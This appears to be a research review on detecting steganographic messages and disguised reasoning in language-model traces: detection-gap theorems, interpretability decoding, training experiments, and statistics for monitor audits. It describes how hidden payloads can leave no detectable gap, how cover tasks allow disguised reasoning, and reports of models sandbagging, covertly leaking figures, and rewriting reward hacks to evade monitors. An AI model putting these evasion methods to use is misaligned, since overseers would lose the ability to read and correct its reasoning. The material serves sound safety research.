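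The researchers also measured the gap for the six codes they had planted in loan summaries to test paraphrasing. The receivers had always decided correctly. The sentinel, which had trained on 1,500 ordinary summaries, was right 68% of the time on other ordinary summaries, so the expected gap was about 30 percentage points.

| What carried the hidden nationality | Gap on the original summaries (points) | Gap after strong rewriting (points) |
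|---|---|---|
| Capital or small letters in headings | 52 | 13 |
| Numbered or bulleted list | 34 | 8 |
| Choice between two near-synonyms | 28 | −32 |
| Active or passive voice | 27 | −21 |
| Neutral summary or sceptical memo | 48 | 42 |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 28 | 30 |

All six codes produced a gap. The negative figures arose because rewriting damaged the receivers' ability to decide far more than the sentinel's.

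Two of the original gaps were larger than expected. The summaries with coded headings were in a style unfamiliar to the sentinel, which tended to accept every applicant. When the researchers had it restate each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, so about 17 points of the 52-point gap came from the unfamiliar style. Restating did not help with the sceptical memos. The receiver could recognise and ignore the invented concerns in them, but those concerns misled the sentinel, so the researchers consider that gap genuine.

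Unlike the paraphrase test, this method found the codes carried by meaning. But it had an advantage because the researchers knew the codes affected loan decisions and tested those decisions.

### How hidden content can leave no gap

The appendix to Anwar and colleagues' paper proves several limits on the method. The proofs divide a trace into a public part $Z_0$, which anyone can read, and a payload $S$ encrypted with a one-time pad, a cipher that reveals nothing without its key. The two readers are equally good at everything except decryption, which only the receiver can do. Under these assumptions, the gap equals the receiver's gain from the payload beyond what the question and the public part already provide:

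$$\Delta=I_{\text{rec}}(S\to Y\mid X,Z_0).$$

If the payload is irrelevant to the auditor's task, as a watermark is, the gap is zero regardless of the payload's length. Anwar and colleagues regard this as mostly an advantage because they aim to prevent harmful uses.

The first incompleteness theorem concerns information missing from the test. Let $Y$ be a yes-or-no answer, coded as 1 or 0, and let $W$ be a random bit that has nothing to do with $Y$. The writer can see $W$, which might record whether a session number is odd. It hides

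$$S=Y\oplus W,$$

which is 0 if the two bits match and 1 if they differ. Suppose the auditor replays the trace without the session number. The receiver can decrypt $S$, but a match is equally likely whether $Y$ is 0 or 1, so $S$ does not help it answer. Both readers gain only from the public part, and the gap is exactly zero.

If the auditor includes the session number, the receiver can combine it with $S$ and always answer correctly. The sentinel still cannot decrypt $S$, so its accuracy stays at some level $\gamma$ below 1. The gap is then $1-\gamma$, or 40 percentage points if the sentinel is right 60% of the time.

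For an agent that browses the web or uses tools, the missing information could be anything in its surroundings that the auditor failed to reproduce. Anwar and colleagues add that this information need not be an explicit feature of the environment. For example, a model might respond to a hidden message only when it believes nobody is testing it.

The second theorem shows that no finite list of tasks is enough. For any list, a writer can choose a random bit that is independent of the prompt and of every answer on the list, then encrypt it in the trace. The bit helps with none of the listed tasks, so every gap is zero. But if the auditor adds the task of naming the bit, the receiver is always right and the sentinel can only guess, so the gap on that task is 50 percentage points.

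This theorem is more worrying for hidden messages than for hidden reasoning. A model could use a random bit to signal to another agent whether to go ahead with a plan they had already agreed on, but a random bit could not be an intermediate result that the model worked out from its prompt. Hidden reasoning leaves no gap only if it doesn't help with the auditor's tasks, or if the public part of the trace already gives the same help.

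Adding tasks can never enlarge the set of payloads that every task misses. This guarantee holds for exact gaps. When gaps are estimated from a limited number of test questions, each added task is another chance for a gap to appear by accident.

A message can also take effect too late for any of the tasks to detect it. If one copy of a model stores an instruction for use next month, its decisions today may be the same with or without that instruction.

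### Choosing the task

An experiment by Anwar and colleagues shows how much the normalised gap depends on the task given to the readers. They inserted sentences about being evaluated into a random half of a model's mathematical traces, then put the words into cipher but left the numbers unchanged. With every word in cipher, the gap was about 0.01 when the readers had to solve the problem, because the numbers were enough to solve it, and 0.99 when they had to decide whether the trace mentioned being evaluated. An auditor who tested only the mathematics would have missed the hidden sentences.

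Testing whether readers reach the right answer can also mislead because readers can copy an answer stated in the trace. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) studied how models use each other's traces and found that, on competition mathematics, readers who had to answer at once benefited largely from traces that already stated the answer. If a model wrote its steps in a secret code and its conclusion in plain English, the author and an outside reader could both copy the conclusion and would score almost the same. To avoid this, an auditor could remove the conclusion or ask about an intermediate step.

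Anwar and colleagues recommend using a set of tasks based on specific threats. For future work, they suggest versions of the method that would not require choosing a task, such as having both readers reconstruct missing parts of the trace.

### Choosing the second reader

A gap can appear even when nothing is hidden. Anwar and colleagues prove this with a target $Y$ that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and a signal that contains no code, only $Y$ plus random noise. A receiver that guesses 1 whenever the signal exceeds ½ is right 69% of the time. A sentinel that can only guess 1 is right 50% of the time, so the gap is 19 percentage points.

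Ordinary reasoning can have the same effect if it is too terse for the sentinel. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) gave models each other's traces and found that the benefit of the most compressed traces varied by reader. Some readers gave the wrong answer even when the trace stated the right one. The study shows that a reader can fail to use a trace that conceals nothing, but it does not prove that compression was the cause, because the traces also differed in style and correctness.

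A weak sentinel can also hide a real difference, because it may gain more from the legible part of the trace. In the school mathematics experiment, a smaller Qwen model acting as the sentinel improved from 15% to 93% with traces in plain English, while the receiver improved from 32% to 91%. When a quarter of the words were in cipher, the normalised gap was −0.04 with this sentinel and 0.09 with the equally capable one.

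The sentinel's model family matters as well as its ability. *CoT-X* (2025) found that traces helped models of the same family more consistently than models of other families. A sentinel from another family might therefore process the author's ordinary style poorly and produce a false alarm. One from the author's family would process the style better but might also be able to read the code, in which case the gap would not reveal it.

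Anwar and colleagues suggest comparing several sentinels. A gap that persists with very capable sentinels is stronger evidence of hidden content than one that appears only with a weak sentinel. A capable enough sentinel is hardest to find for the most advanced model, because there may be no trusted outsider of equal ability. An auditor who mainly wants to know whether people can follow the reasoning could use human readers as the sentinel. A gap would then show that the trace contains something useful that people miss, whether or not it was hidden deliberately.

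### When the receiver hides its ability

The definition compares the best score each reader could achieve, but an auditor sees only the scores they do achieve. The measured gap will be too large if the auditor's prompt doesn't elicit the sentinel's full ability, and too small if it doesn't elicit the receiver's.

A receiver could cause the second error by sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability. Anwar and colleagues argue that sandbagging is harder here than in an ordinary test. A receiver that ignored the trace completely would look suspicious, so it would have to match the sentinel's performance. In the example with four accuracies, it would have to lower its score from 91% to about 67% without knowing the target. The auditor can make this harder by keeping the sentinel's identity secret or using several sentinels.

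This argument is reasonable but untested, because the receivers in the experiments had no training to conceal their abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) offers a way to test it. In that study, one team trained models to underperform unless given a password, and another team tried to identify those models. Each underperforming model had to do at least ten percentage points better on some task with the password. A tester could similarly train a receiver to use a known code only when given a password, then check whether an auditor without the password can find the gap.

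### Reading the hidden content inside the network

An auditor with access to a network's internal activity may be able to recover encoded reasoning directly. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model to write its reasoning in a simple letter-substitution cipher and its answers in English. They trained it on 85,500 of the original model's responses, with the reasoning converted to cipher.

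The model correctly answered 72% of 50 test questions. Each question required two intermediate steps, such as identifying a famous person and then the state where that person was born, before naming the state's capital. The model's traces included the right person in 73.5% of cases and the right state in 83.7%.

To decode the traces, Fang and Marks used the logit lens. A language model processes text through a series of layers and converts the last layer's activity into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer, which shows what the network would predict if it stopped there. At intermediate to late layers, most clearly around layer 58, the prediction was often the English translation of the word the model was writing in cipher.

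Fang and Marks collected the predicted words throughout each trace and dropped repetitions. A small language model then turned these fragments into a readable paragraph, and a larger one graded how closely the paragraph matched the true reasoning. The decoding used neither the cipher nor the original model. Paragraphs based on layer 58 scored much higher than those based on layer 40, and keeping only the network's most confident predictions improved the scores further. For a question about the American president in 1905, the fragments included "Roosevelt", "New York" and "Albany", which were enough to follow the reasoning.

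The cipher was an easy case. Each coded word corresponded to one English word, and Fang and Marks taught it with light training that may have left most of the network's English processing intact. They warn that a code emerging during reinforcement learning could be more complex and correspond less closely to English. The text was also obviously coded, so the experiment does not show whether the logit lens would reveal reasoning disguised as an ordinary answer to another question.

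*Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) studied models that had learned to hide a secret in their output. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict each hidden bit from the network's activity. At the final layer, the classifiers were 95% to 100% accurate on these models, compared with about 60% on the original models. These classifiers require knowing the encoding scheme. A version that did not require it found a smaller difference between the two groups of models.

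Reading internal activity could complement the steganographic gap, because it might reveal what the hidden content is as well as how useful it is. When nobody knows the true reasoning, an auditor could test the decoding by giving the sentinel the decoded text along with the trace and measuring the gap again. If the gap closed and the decoded text did not simply state the answer, the decoding probably recovered what the receiver was using.

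## Whether models can compute inside disguised text

The tests described so far check traces for hidden content. A developer can also ask whether the model can reason in disguise at all. If it can't, a normal-looking trace is informative even without a detector that works against every possible code.

Suppose that sabotaging a company's software takes fifty steps of planning, each depending on the one before, and that a model can do only five without writing anything down. The model would then have to write out its plan. A monitor would read a plan in plain words, and would notice a cipher because it could not follow the text. The only other option is steganographic reasoning, in which the model hides the plan in text that looks like ordinary reasoning. If the model cannot do that, a legible trace with no sabotage in it is evidence that the model was not planning any.

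This argument from inability does not depend on the model's goals, but it applies only to harms that need long reasoning. It also requires the monitor to see everything the model can write and later read back, including notes in files and commands to tools. The argument does not rule out steganographic messaging, which requires no hidden computation.

### Why some tasks need written steps

A network with $L$ layers processes a text by applying the layers one after another. When it writes a token, that token goes back in at the bottom layer. Without writing, information can only move upwards, even when the network consults earlier parts of the text. The longest chain of layers through which a calculation can pass is therefore

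$$D_{\text{silent}}=L,\qquad D_{\text{written}}\le(n+1)L,$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens written before the answer. A network with 80 layers has a chain of 80 when it answers at once, and a chain of up to about 80,000 after writing 1,000 tokens.

Many tasks don't need a long chain. A network can find whether a list of coin flips contains an odd or even number of heads by counting them in parallel, because their order doesn't matter. The shuffled-cups task is harder because the order of the moves does matter. Schulz and colleagues put a ball under the first of five cups and allowed two kinds of move. One shifts every cup along one place, with the last going to the front, and the other swaps the first cup with the second and the fourth with the fifth. A shift followed by a swap returns the ball to the first place, but a swap followed by a shift leaves it in the third, so counting each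 kind of move is not enough to find the ball.

Transformers, the standard design for language models, can silently solve only problems in the complexity class $\mathsf{TC}^0$, which are those that fixed-depth circuits can solve if their components can count. Tracking the cups is as hard as any problem in $\mathsf{NC}^1$, a class whose circuits can grow deeper as the input gets longer. If $\mathsf{NC}^1$ contains problems outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$, as is widely conjectured, a fixed transformer can track the ball silently for only a limited number of moves. Beyond that, it has to write down where the ball is.

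The theory does not determine the limit, which could be high. Two successive moves are equivalent to a single rearrangement, so a network could combine the moves in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Ten moves would take four such rounds and a thousand would take ten, and a network with dozens of layers might have enough layers for that. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model has learned to do this, so a tester has to measure how well the model does without writing and compare its performance with disguised reasoning to that baseline.

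### Teaching models to reason in disguise

Schulz and colleagues give three possible reasons why nobody has seen steganographic reasoning in a production model. Current training may give models little reason to hide their reasoning, models may lack enough control over their traces, or the skill may be hard to learn. To test how hard the skill is to learn, they explicitly asked or trained models to use it. They also switched off the trace and had the models hide the computation in their visible answers, so that poor control over the trace could not explain a failure.

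In each test, a model answered an ordinary question while tracking a hidden state, such as the ball's position, and used the form of its answer to record each new state. It then gave the final state on a separate line, which the researchers removed before a monitor, GPT-5-mini, rated the answer for suspicious content. For comparison, the researchers also tested messaging, where the prompt supplied the states, and encoded reasoning, where the model had no ordinary question to answer.

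The first experiments used in-context learning, where the prompt describes the task and gives worked examples but the model's weights do not change. Several of the eight frontier models could send messages that were both accurate and inconspicuous, but essentially none could do so when they had to track the ball themselves. They recorded the first few positions correctly and then did no better than chance. They probably worked out those positions silently and wrote them down, which is messaging, but could not read the record back and continue from it. No model found the ball more often with disguised reasoning than with no reasoning. GPT-5.5 did improve with encoded reasoning, but more examples did not help it reason in disguise.

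Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model that had to track a two-valued state through five steps. The model learned encoded reasoning almost at once and messaging within about a hundred training steps. With steganographic reasoning, it still recorded only 69% of the states correctly after 760 training steps. A model that got the first two states right and guessed the rest would average 70%. Letting the model design its own code did not help.

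A model can fail under reinforcement learning because it never happened to produce the right behaviour, so there was nothing to reward. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this by training the model on finished examples. The table below gives the number of training steps each model needed to record 95% of the states correctly. For models that did not reach 95%, it gives the step at which the researchers stopped and the accuracy by then.

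| Model | Running total: messaging | Running total: steganographic reasoning | Five cups: messaging | Five cups: steganographic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | Stopped at 1,400 (40%) |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Stopped at 10,000 (39%) | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Stopped at 21,000 (52%) | 1,900 | Stopped at 19,000 (50%) |
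| Inkling | 1,000 | Stopped at 2,000 (36%) | Not tested | Not tested |

Guessing would score 33% on the running-total task, which had three possible values, and 20% on the cups task. Encoded reasoning took no more than 200 steps in any run. Six of the eleven attempts at steganographic reasoning succeeded, and those took 2.4 to 20 times as much training as messaging did.

Two of the five failures are weak evidence. The researchers stopped the Inkling run and the Qwen run on the cups after only twice as many steps as messaging took, and none of the successful runs had finished within that many steps. Inkling was the largest model in the comparison, but its run was too short to show much about whether size helps. The other three failures are stronger evidence because those runs lasted about ten times as long as messaging.

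### A cover task that made it easy

The results changed when Schulz and colleagues used a different ordinary question. The model had to fill a bag with valuable items without exceeding a weight limit, by trying many arbitrary combinations and keeping the best. Nothing in the puzzle determines which combinations to try, so the model could use those choices to record the hidden state.

Of nine frontier models that received only a prompt with examples, GPT-5.5 succeeded. It recorded all 24 states correctly and gave the right final state 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer without reasoning. Guessing would give 50%. The task lies within $\mathsf{TC}^0$, so a network could in principle track the two-valued state without writing it down. The evidence that GPT-5.5 used its hidden record is therefore its low accuracy without reasoning, not complexity theory.

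The 35-billion-parameter Qwen model went from chance to 100% accuracy on a nine-step version of the task in about twenty training steps of reinforcement learning, which rewarded each correctly recorded state. Real training more often rewards only the outcome, so the researchers repeated the run with a reward for the final answer alone. The same model then stayed at chance, but a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 100% by training step 30. It also learned to record every intermediate state correctly, although this earned no reward. The larger model did not invent the code, which the prompt had described, but it did discover that keeping a hidden record was the way to get the answer right.

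To check whether successful models relied on their records, Schulz and colleagues changed one recorded state and let the model continue. A model that was calculating silently should have returned to the true sequence, but after the first three or four states, none did. Most carried the error forward, including both models that had learned the packing puzzle through reinforcement learning, while two of the fine-tuned models produced states that fitted neither the true sequence nor the altered one. Schulz and colleagues call this good but not conclusive evidence, because an altered record is unfamiliar text. The test also covers only cases where a model's record and its silent calculation disagree, and the model may behave differently when they agree.

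They suggest that disguised reasoning is hard because, in a single forward pass, the network has to read the last state, work out the next one, encode it and continue a sensible answer to an unrelated question. The packing puzzle removes most of the last task, since any combination will do. The experiments were not designed to test this explanation, but it gives monitors an idea of where to look. AI agents make many choices that hardly affect their work, such as what to name a variable in a program, so a long agent transcript may be an easier place to hide reasoning than an essay.

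### What other experiments found

*NEST* reached a similar conclusion with different hidden tasks, including arithmetic, equations and mazes. For each of five models, it selected problems the model could usually solve with visible reasoning but not by answering directly. Disguised reasoning counted as a success only if the hidden answer was right, a monitor did not detect the reasoning, and the model failed the same problem both when it answered directly and when it first wrote 400 full stops. The success rate was zero in most of the 18 combinations of model and task, and at most 11% in the rest.

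Both models solved more problems after writing full stops than through disguised reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 128 problems only with full stops and none only with disguised reasoning. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 18 and 9. Full stops carry no intermediate results, so a failure to record useful ones in the disguised text can't fully explain the gap. Writing that text also seems to have taken up capacity that the models could otherwise have used to solve the problem.

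Only five models attempted these problems. The 34 models in the wider evaluation took a messaging test, in which they hid a given sequence of numbers in an answer to an everyday question. Claude Opus 4.5 did best. It got 54% of the shortest sequences completely right, and it made no mistakes when the sequence was eight single digits. No model got a sequence of 16 or more digits completely right. Average accuracy rose from 43% for Claude Opus 4 to 55% for Opus 4.5, so this part of the skill improved between those versions.

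Zolkowski, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues (2025), in *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs*, found that the models of the time could not hide even short messages from a monitor under ordinary conditions. The models could hide messages if they had an unmonitored scratchpad and could agree on a code beforehand. The best result for disguised reasoning was a small improvement in tracking a two-valued state through a few updates. Schulz and colleagues repeated that experiment and concluded that the improvement probably did not come from steganographic reasoning.

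Models can struggle to reason even in an undisguised code. In a 2025 study of 28 ciphers, Guo and colleagues found that models often became much worse at mathematics when reasoning in a cipher, although they could translate the same cipher accurately. The models reasoned well in widely used ciphers, which presumably appear often in training data. The codes that Schulz and colleagues used for encoded reasoning only had to record one of a few states, which may be why models learned them so quickly. The results from Schulz and colleagues do not imply that a model could work through a whole mathematical argument in a private language.

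Penalising words in the trace produces another kind of change. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues, 2025) studied models that were penalised for using certain words but still rewarded for the behaviour those words described. The models replaced the penalised words with others and continued to reason as before. They also replaced related words that the training had not penalised.

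The result was encoded reasoning, and even that was hard to produce at first. *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?*, a report on earlier work for the same project, describes a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned to encode words it needed for a simple task. Other attempts usually stalled because the model never found a working code or found a way to evade the monitor without one. The experiments show a realistic route from ordinary training pressure to encoded reasoning, but they don't show that the same pressure would teach a model the harder skill.

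### Control over the trace

A model that can reason in disguised text must also be able to produce that text in its trace, where it may have less control over its wording than in its answers. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported tests of this control in 13 models. Each of more than 13,000 tasks combined an ordinary problem with an instruction about the trace, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The models followed the instruction between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Many continued to fail even after remarking in their traces that they were not complying.

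Telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised the scores only slightly. Longer reasoning and reinforcement learning both lowered the scores, and reinforcement learning cut one small model's score by a factor of more than ten. OpenAI concluded that control over the trace was unlikely to be a major risk at the time, but cautioned that nobody knew why this control was so low or whether it would stay low.

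Newer models had more control over their traces. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published that September, used problems from the same collection and compared traces of similar length, because short traces are easier to control. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, the opposite of the earlier trend. OpenAI was still investigating the cause, but was fairly confident that it had not put significant direct pressure on the content of the traces.

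In one example, a user asked Astra a trivia question and told it to think about something else. Its trace described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, and its answer was correct. A model may be able to recall a fact in a single forward pass, so Astra may have answered without using the description to reason, even though the trace looks like disguised reasoning. According to OpenAI, the evidence suggests that Astra cannot hide reasoning it needs for a task inside unrelated text.

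OpenAI's result agrees with those of Schulz and colleagues and of *NEST*, and OpenAI tested a more capable model than either of them did. It also shows that models can get much better at controlling their wording without becoming able to reason steganographically. But frontier models can already pass hidden messages in realistic work. In one of OpenAI's tests, models had to covertly leak confidential figures in a summary of a conference. GPT-5.6 Sol hid the figures subtly in the text and images, while Astra usually put them in code conspicuous enough for a monitor to spot.

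### Looking for the ability through its effect on learning

If steganographic reasoning is hard to learn, a model that already has the skill might learn related tasks unusually quickly. Transfer learning is this influence of learning one task on learning another, as when a pianist takes up the organ. *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects* (Shiromani and colleagues, 2026), posted on 4 December, aims to use such effects to test whether a given model has the capability.

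One could apply the idea by teaching the suspected model to compute under an unfamiliar code and counting the training steps. But models can differ in learning speed for other reasons. In the results of Schulz and colleagues, one model took 3,000 steps to learn a running-total task and another took 10,200, though nobody suspects either of having practised in secret. The fairest comparison would be with an earlier version of the same model. The later version might still learn everything faster, so the tester would also have to teach both versions messaging and encoded reasoning separately. The result would be suspicious if the later version learned only the combination faster.

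Such a test could find an ability that the model does not show on request, since to hide it the model would have to resist training rather than just perform badly. But the test could miss a narrow skill. A model that had learned to hide one kind of calculation in program code might have no advantage in learning to hide another kind in prose.

### What a failure to learn leaves open

The packing puzzle shows that test results can depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out an ability. GPT-5.5 appeared unable to reason in disguise with any of the general-purpose codes that Schulz and colleagues gave it, but it did so for 24 steps when given a suitable cover task. *NEST* used only one kind of code in its reasoning tests and relied on prompts alone, so its negative results show what models did under those conditions but don't set a firm upper limit on what they can do.

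Training gives stronger evidence, but Schulz and colleagues had the resources to train only models below the frontier. On the packing puzzle, GPT-5.5 succeeded with prompts alone, and the larger Qwen model succeeded when trained with a reward for only the final answer. Weaker models failed in both kinds of test. The researchers would like the leading laboratories to try the same training on their own models.

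The training examples also left out codes that reword the answer, because the researchers produced the examples automatically and needed codes that a program could add to finished text. But a language model has the most freedom in wording and meaning, and the codes that best survived paraphrasing in the loan-summary experiment used these features. The runs in which models designed their own codes partly fill this gap. Schulz and colleagues consider it possible but unlikely that some inconspicuous code suits any text and is easy to learn.

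Other features of the experiments made the task easier than it would be for a misaligned model. The hidden calculations were far simpler than planning an escape from a company's servers, and the models received explicit instructions and frequent feedback. A model that fails under these conditions is unlikely to acquire the skill by accident in similar training. These results are good evidence about the models tested, but they become less relevant as new models appear. The prompting experiments took place in July 2026, and OpenAI's reassuring result on control over the trace held for about six months.

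A capable model might also hide its ability. According to OpenAI, Astra can deliberately underperform in evaluations when told to, without alerting monitors built to catch this. If such a model scored low on a prompted test of disguised reasoning, it might lack the ability or be hiding it. Tests that train the model, through reinforcement learning or fine-tuning, are harder to evade because training changes its behaviour directly, but nobody has published such tests on a model like Astra.

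### Reasoning that never reaches the text

The argument from inability also fails if the model can do the harmful reasoning silently, because it then has nothing to disguise. OpenAI found that Astra can complete additional tasks without a reasoning trace, including some that require an immediate numerical answer and so give it no chance to reason elsewhere. Tests by UK AISI suggest that the tasks it can complete this way may have become about ten times longer, measured by the time a person would need. In December 2026, UK AISI reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening.

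Part of this growth may come from ordinary progress. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models do more without written reasoning when their base models have lower perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Developers train base models to predict text better, so if the relationship holds, fewer tasks will require a written trace, even if nobody intends that.

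A change in design could shrink it faster. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had used a technique called recurrent depth, or looped transformers, in part of Astra's architecture. As *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* explains, such a network can apply the same layers several times before it produces a token. If a block of $m$ layers runs $k$ times, the longest silent chain becomes

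$$D_{\text{silent}}=L+(k-1)m.$$

For example, running 40 of a network's 80 layers four times would lengthen the chain from 80 to 200. With any fixed number of loops, the network would remain within $\mathsf{TC}^0$, so if the conjecture is right, it would still have to write down the ball's position in a long enough game. But the game might have to be much longer than it would without loops. If a network tracked the cups by combining moves in pairs, each additional round would double the number of moves it could handle, so five more rounds would take it from 32 moves to 1,024.

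The reported design uses loops to add depth before each token, but a longer calculation can still return to the bottom layer only through the text. This makes it less radical than a design that carries unwritten thoughts from each token to the next without limit. According to Gizmodo, one safety researcher, Greenblatt, wrote that the design might be the worst single development for AI safety so far, while OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused" without denying that Astra used the technique. The system card attributes Astra's greater control over its trace to something other than its architecture, but that does not show how much the architecture adds to its silent reasoning.

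Outsiders could judge the effect better if developers disclosed how much sequential computation a model can perform without writing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a measure of this, opaque serial depth, in 2026, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has worked out a specific version for companies to report. It measures how much computation a model's design permits, but the model may use only part of that. In the experiments with the cups, models lost track of the ball after three or four moves, although their layers might have allowed many more. A developer would therefore need both the disclosed depth and direct tests of each new model to decide which harmful tasks still require a written trace.

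## What a test that finds nothing can establish

Anthropic's published tests for encoded reasoning found none. How much such a result shows depends on how likely the test was to find hidden content if there had been any. Veterinary researchers face the same problem when a country wants to show that its cattle are free of a disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, in which researchers assume that the infection is present at some low level, called the design prevalence, and calculate how likely their survey would be to miss it. If that probability is small enough, the country can claim that any infection is below the design prevalence.

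### The limit that zero alarms set

Suppose that a share $\pi$ of a model's traces carry messages hidden by one scheme, and that a detector has power $w$ against it. A tester draws $n$ traces independently, and the detector raises no alarm. Leaving false alarms aside, the probability of this result is

$$(1-\pi w)^n\approx e^{-n\pi w}.$$

The larger the share, the more surprising a clean result would be. Since $e^{-3}$ is about 0.05, the probability falls to 5% when $n\pi w=3$. With 95% confidence, therefore,

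$$\pi<\frac{3}{nw}.$$

With 3,000 traces and a power of 0.6, the limit is 3/1,800, or 0.17%. If the true share were higher, the test would find nothing in fewer than one in 20 such samples. A model that writes a million traces a day could hide messages in more than 1,600 of them and still be below this limit.

The simpler rule $3/n$ assumes the test never misses. *Baseline molecular surveillance of monkeypox virus in wildlife and exotic animals* planned to use this rule if all 1,248 animal samples tested negative, which would give an upper limit of 0.24% on the virus's prevalence. With a test power of 0.6, the same result would give an upper limit of 0.40%.

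Real detectors also raise false alarms. One with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 30 of 3,000 innocent traces. Disease surveys can usually ignore this problem because, as Meletis and colleagues explain, vets investigate each positive result until they confirm or refute it. Testers of reasoning traces have no equivalent way to confirm a positive result, and researchers still cannot say for certain what o3's strange words were for.

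A tester can instead count the alarms and allow for the false ones. If $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate, the expected number of alarms is

$$n[\alpha+(w-\alpha)\pi],$$

a formula that *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* uses for a parasitic infection. If 30 of the 3,000 traces raise an alarm, exactly as many as an innocent model would produce on average, its approximation limits the altered share to about 0.5%. That is three times the limit from zero alarms. It also depends on knowing $\alpha$ precisely. If the true false-alarm rate were 0.8% instead of 1%, the limit would be about 0.85%, and measuring the rate requires traces that the tester knows to be innocent.

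### Which power to use

The formula uses the test's power against a particular scheme. The table shows how the limit from 3,000 clean traces changes with that power.

| Detector's power against the scheme | Upper limit on the share of traces that use it |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.17% |
| 0.15 | 0.67% |
| 0.01 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 100% |

A tester can measure a detector's power against schemes that someone has built, but the model may use a different one. Averaging the power over several known schemes does not solve this. Suppose a detector always catches six of ten schemes and never catches the other four. Its average power is 0.6, but a model that has learned one scheme will probably keep using it, and if that scheme is one of the four, the detector will miss it in every trace, however many the tester collects. The formula assumes that misses fall at random among the traces, so a claim about a whole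 class of schemes has to use the detector's lowest power against any scheme in the class.

The measured power is also uncertain. If a tester tries the detector on only 20 altered traces and it catches 12, the estimated power is 0.6, but the 95% lower limit is about 0.39. Using 0.39 instead of 0.6 raises the limit on the altered share from 0.17% to 0.26%. The overall confidence could also be as low as 90%, because either estimate could be wrong.

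### How far a clean result should change an opinion

The limit above does not tell a tester how likely it is that the model hides messages at all. That also depends on what the tester believed beforehand. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model uses a certain scheme, then runs a test with a power of 0.15 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. If the test raises no alarm, Bayes' theorem gives a new probability of

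$$\frac{0.10\times0.85}{0.10\times0.85+0.90\times0.95}\approx 0.09.$$

The clean result lowers the tester's probability that the model is hiding a message from 10% to 9%. In general, a clean result multiplies the odds of hiding by $(1-w)/(1-\alpha)$, which is 0.89 here. Reducing the probability to 1% would take 22 clean results from independent tests, and even a model that hides nothing would pass 22 such tests in a row only about a third of the time.

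If a scheme is perfectly secure, a test that uses only the text raises an alarm equally often whether or not a message is present. The multiplier is then 1, so the probability of a hidden message stays at 10% after any number of clean results.

Even when a more powerful test finds nothing, much of the suspicion can remain. Suppose the original 10% consists of a 5% chance that the model uses a crude scheme, which the test catches 95% of the time, and a 5% chance that it uses a perfectly secure one. With the same false-alarm rate, one clean result reduces the chance of the crude scheme to 0.3%, but the chance of the secure scheme rises slightly, to 5.2%. Further clean results can never bring the total below about 5.3%. To reduce it further, the tester needs a different kind of evidence, such as experiments showing that the model could not use a secure scheme.

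### Planted cases and what they leave out

Testers usually measure a detector's power by planting cases it should catch. Anthropic did this with a system that monitors training for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on Claude Mythos Preview, the monitor flagged about 90% of the planted reward hacks often enough that Anthropic would have treated them as a severe issue. Anthropic later clarified that it had tested only one key component of the monitoring. A tester could measure a steganography detector in the same way by planting hidden messages.

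The monitor caught most of the planted cases, but its misses followed recognisable patterns. It did not reliably flag models that completed only the part of a task that would count towards the score, or a model that stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. It also classified an attempt to misuse a tool as inefficiency. A model that adopted one of these habits could therefore go undetected repeatedly.

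Anthropic also tested a sender that adapts, by having Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of hacks that the monitor reliably caught so that they would be harder to detect. A single attempt lowered detection rates, but every hack stayed above the threshold for a severe issue. When the model could read the monitor's reasoning and try up to 50 versions, about 40% of the hacks fell below the threshold.

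Anthropic considers the second condition unrealistically harsh because it does not train its models against this monitor. But a monitor can influence later models even if they are not trained against it. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, points out that developers who fix the problems a monitor reveals will leave the ones it misses, which favours misbehaviour that evades the monitor. To limit this effect, Anthropic judges possible fixes with a separate, simple test for each problem it finds, rather than with the original monitor.

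Planted cases can include difficult schemes and variants that adapt to the detector. A separate team could design them to avoid repeating the blind spots of the people who built the detector. But planted cases cannot measure the detector's power against a scheme that neither team has thought of.

### From the sample to the model in use

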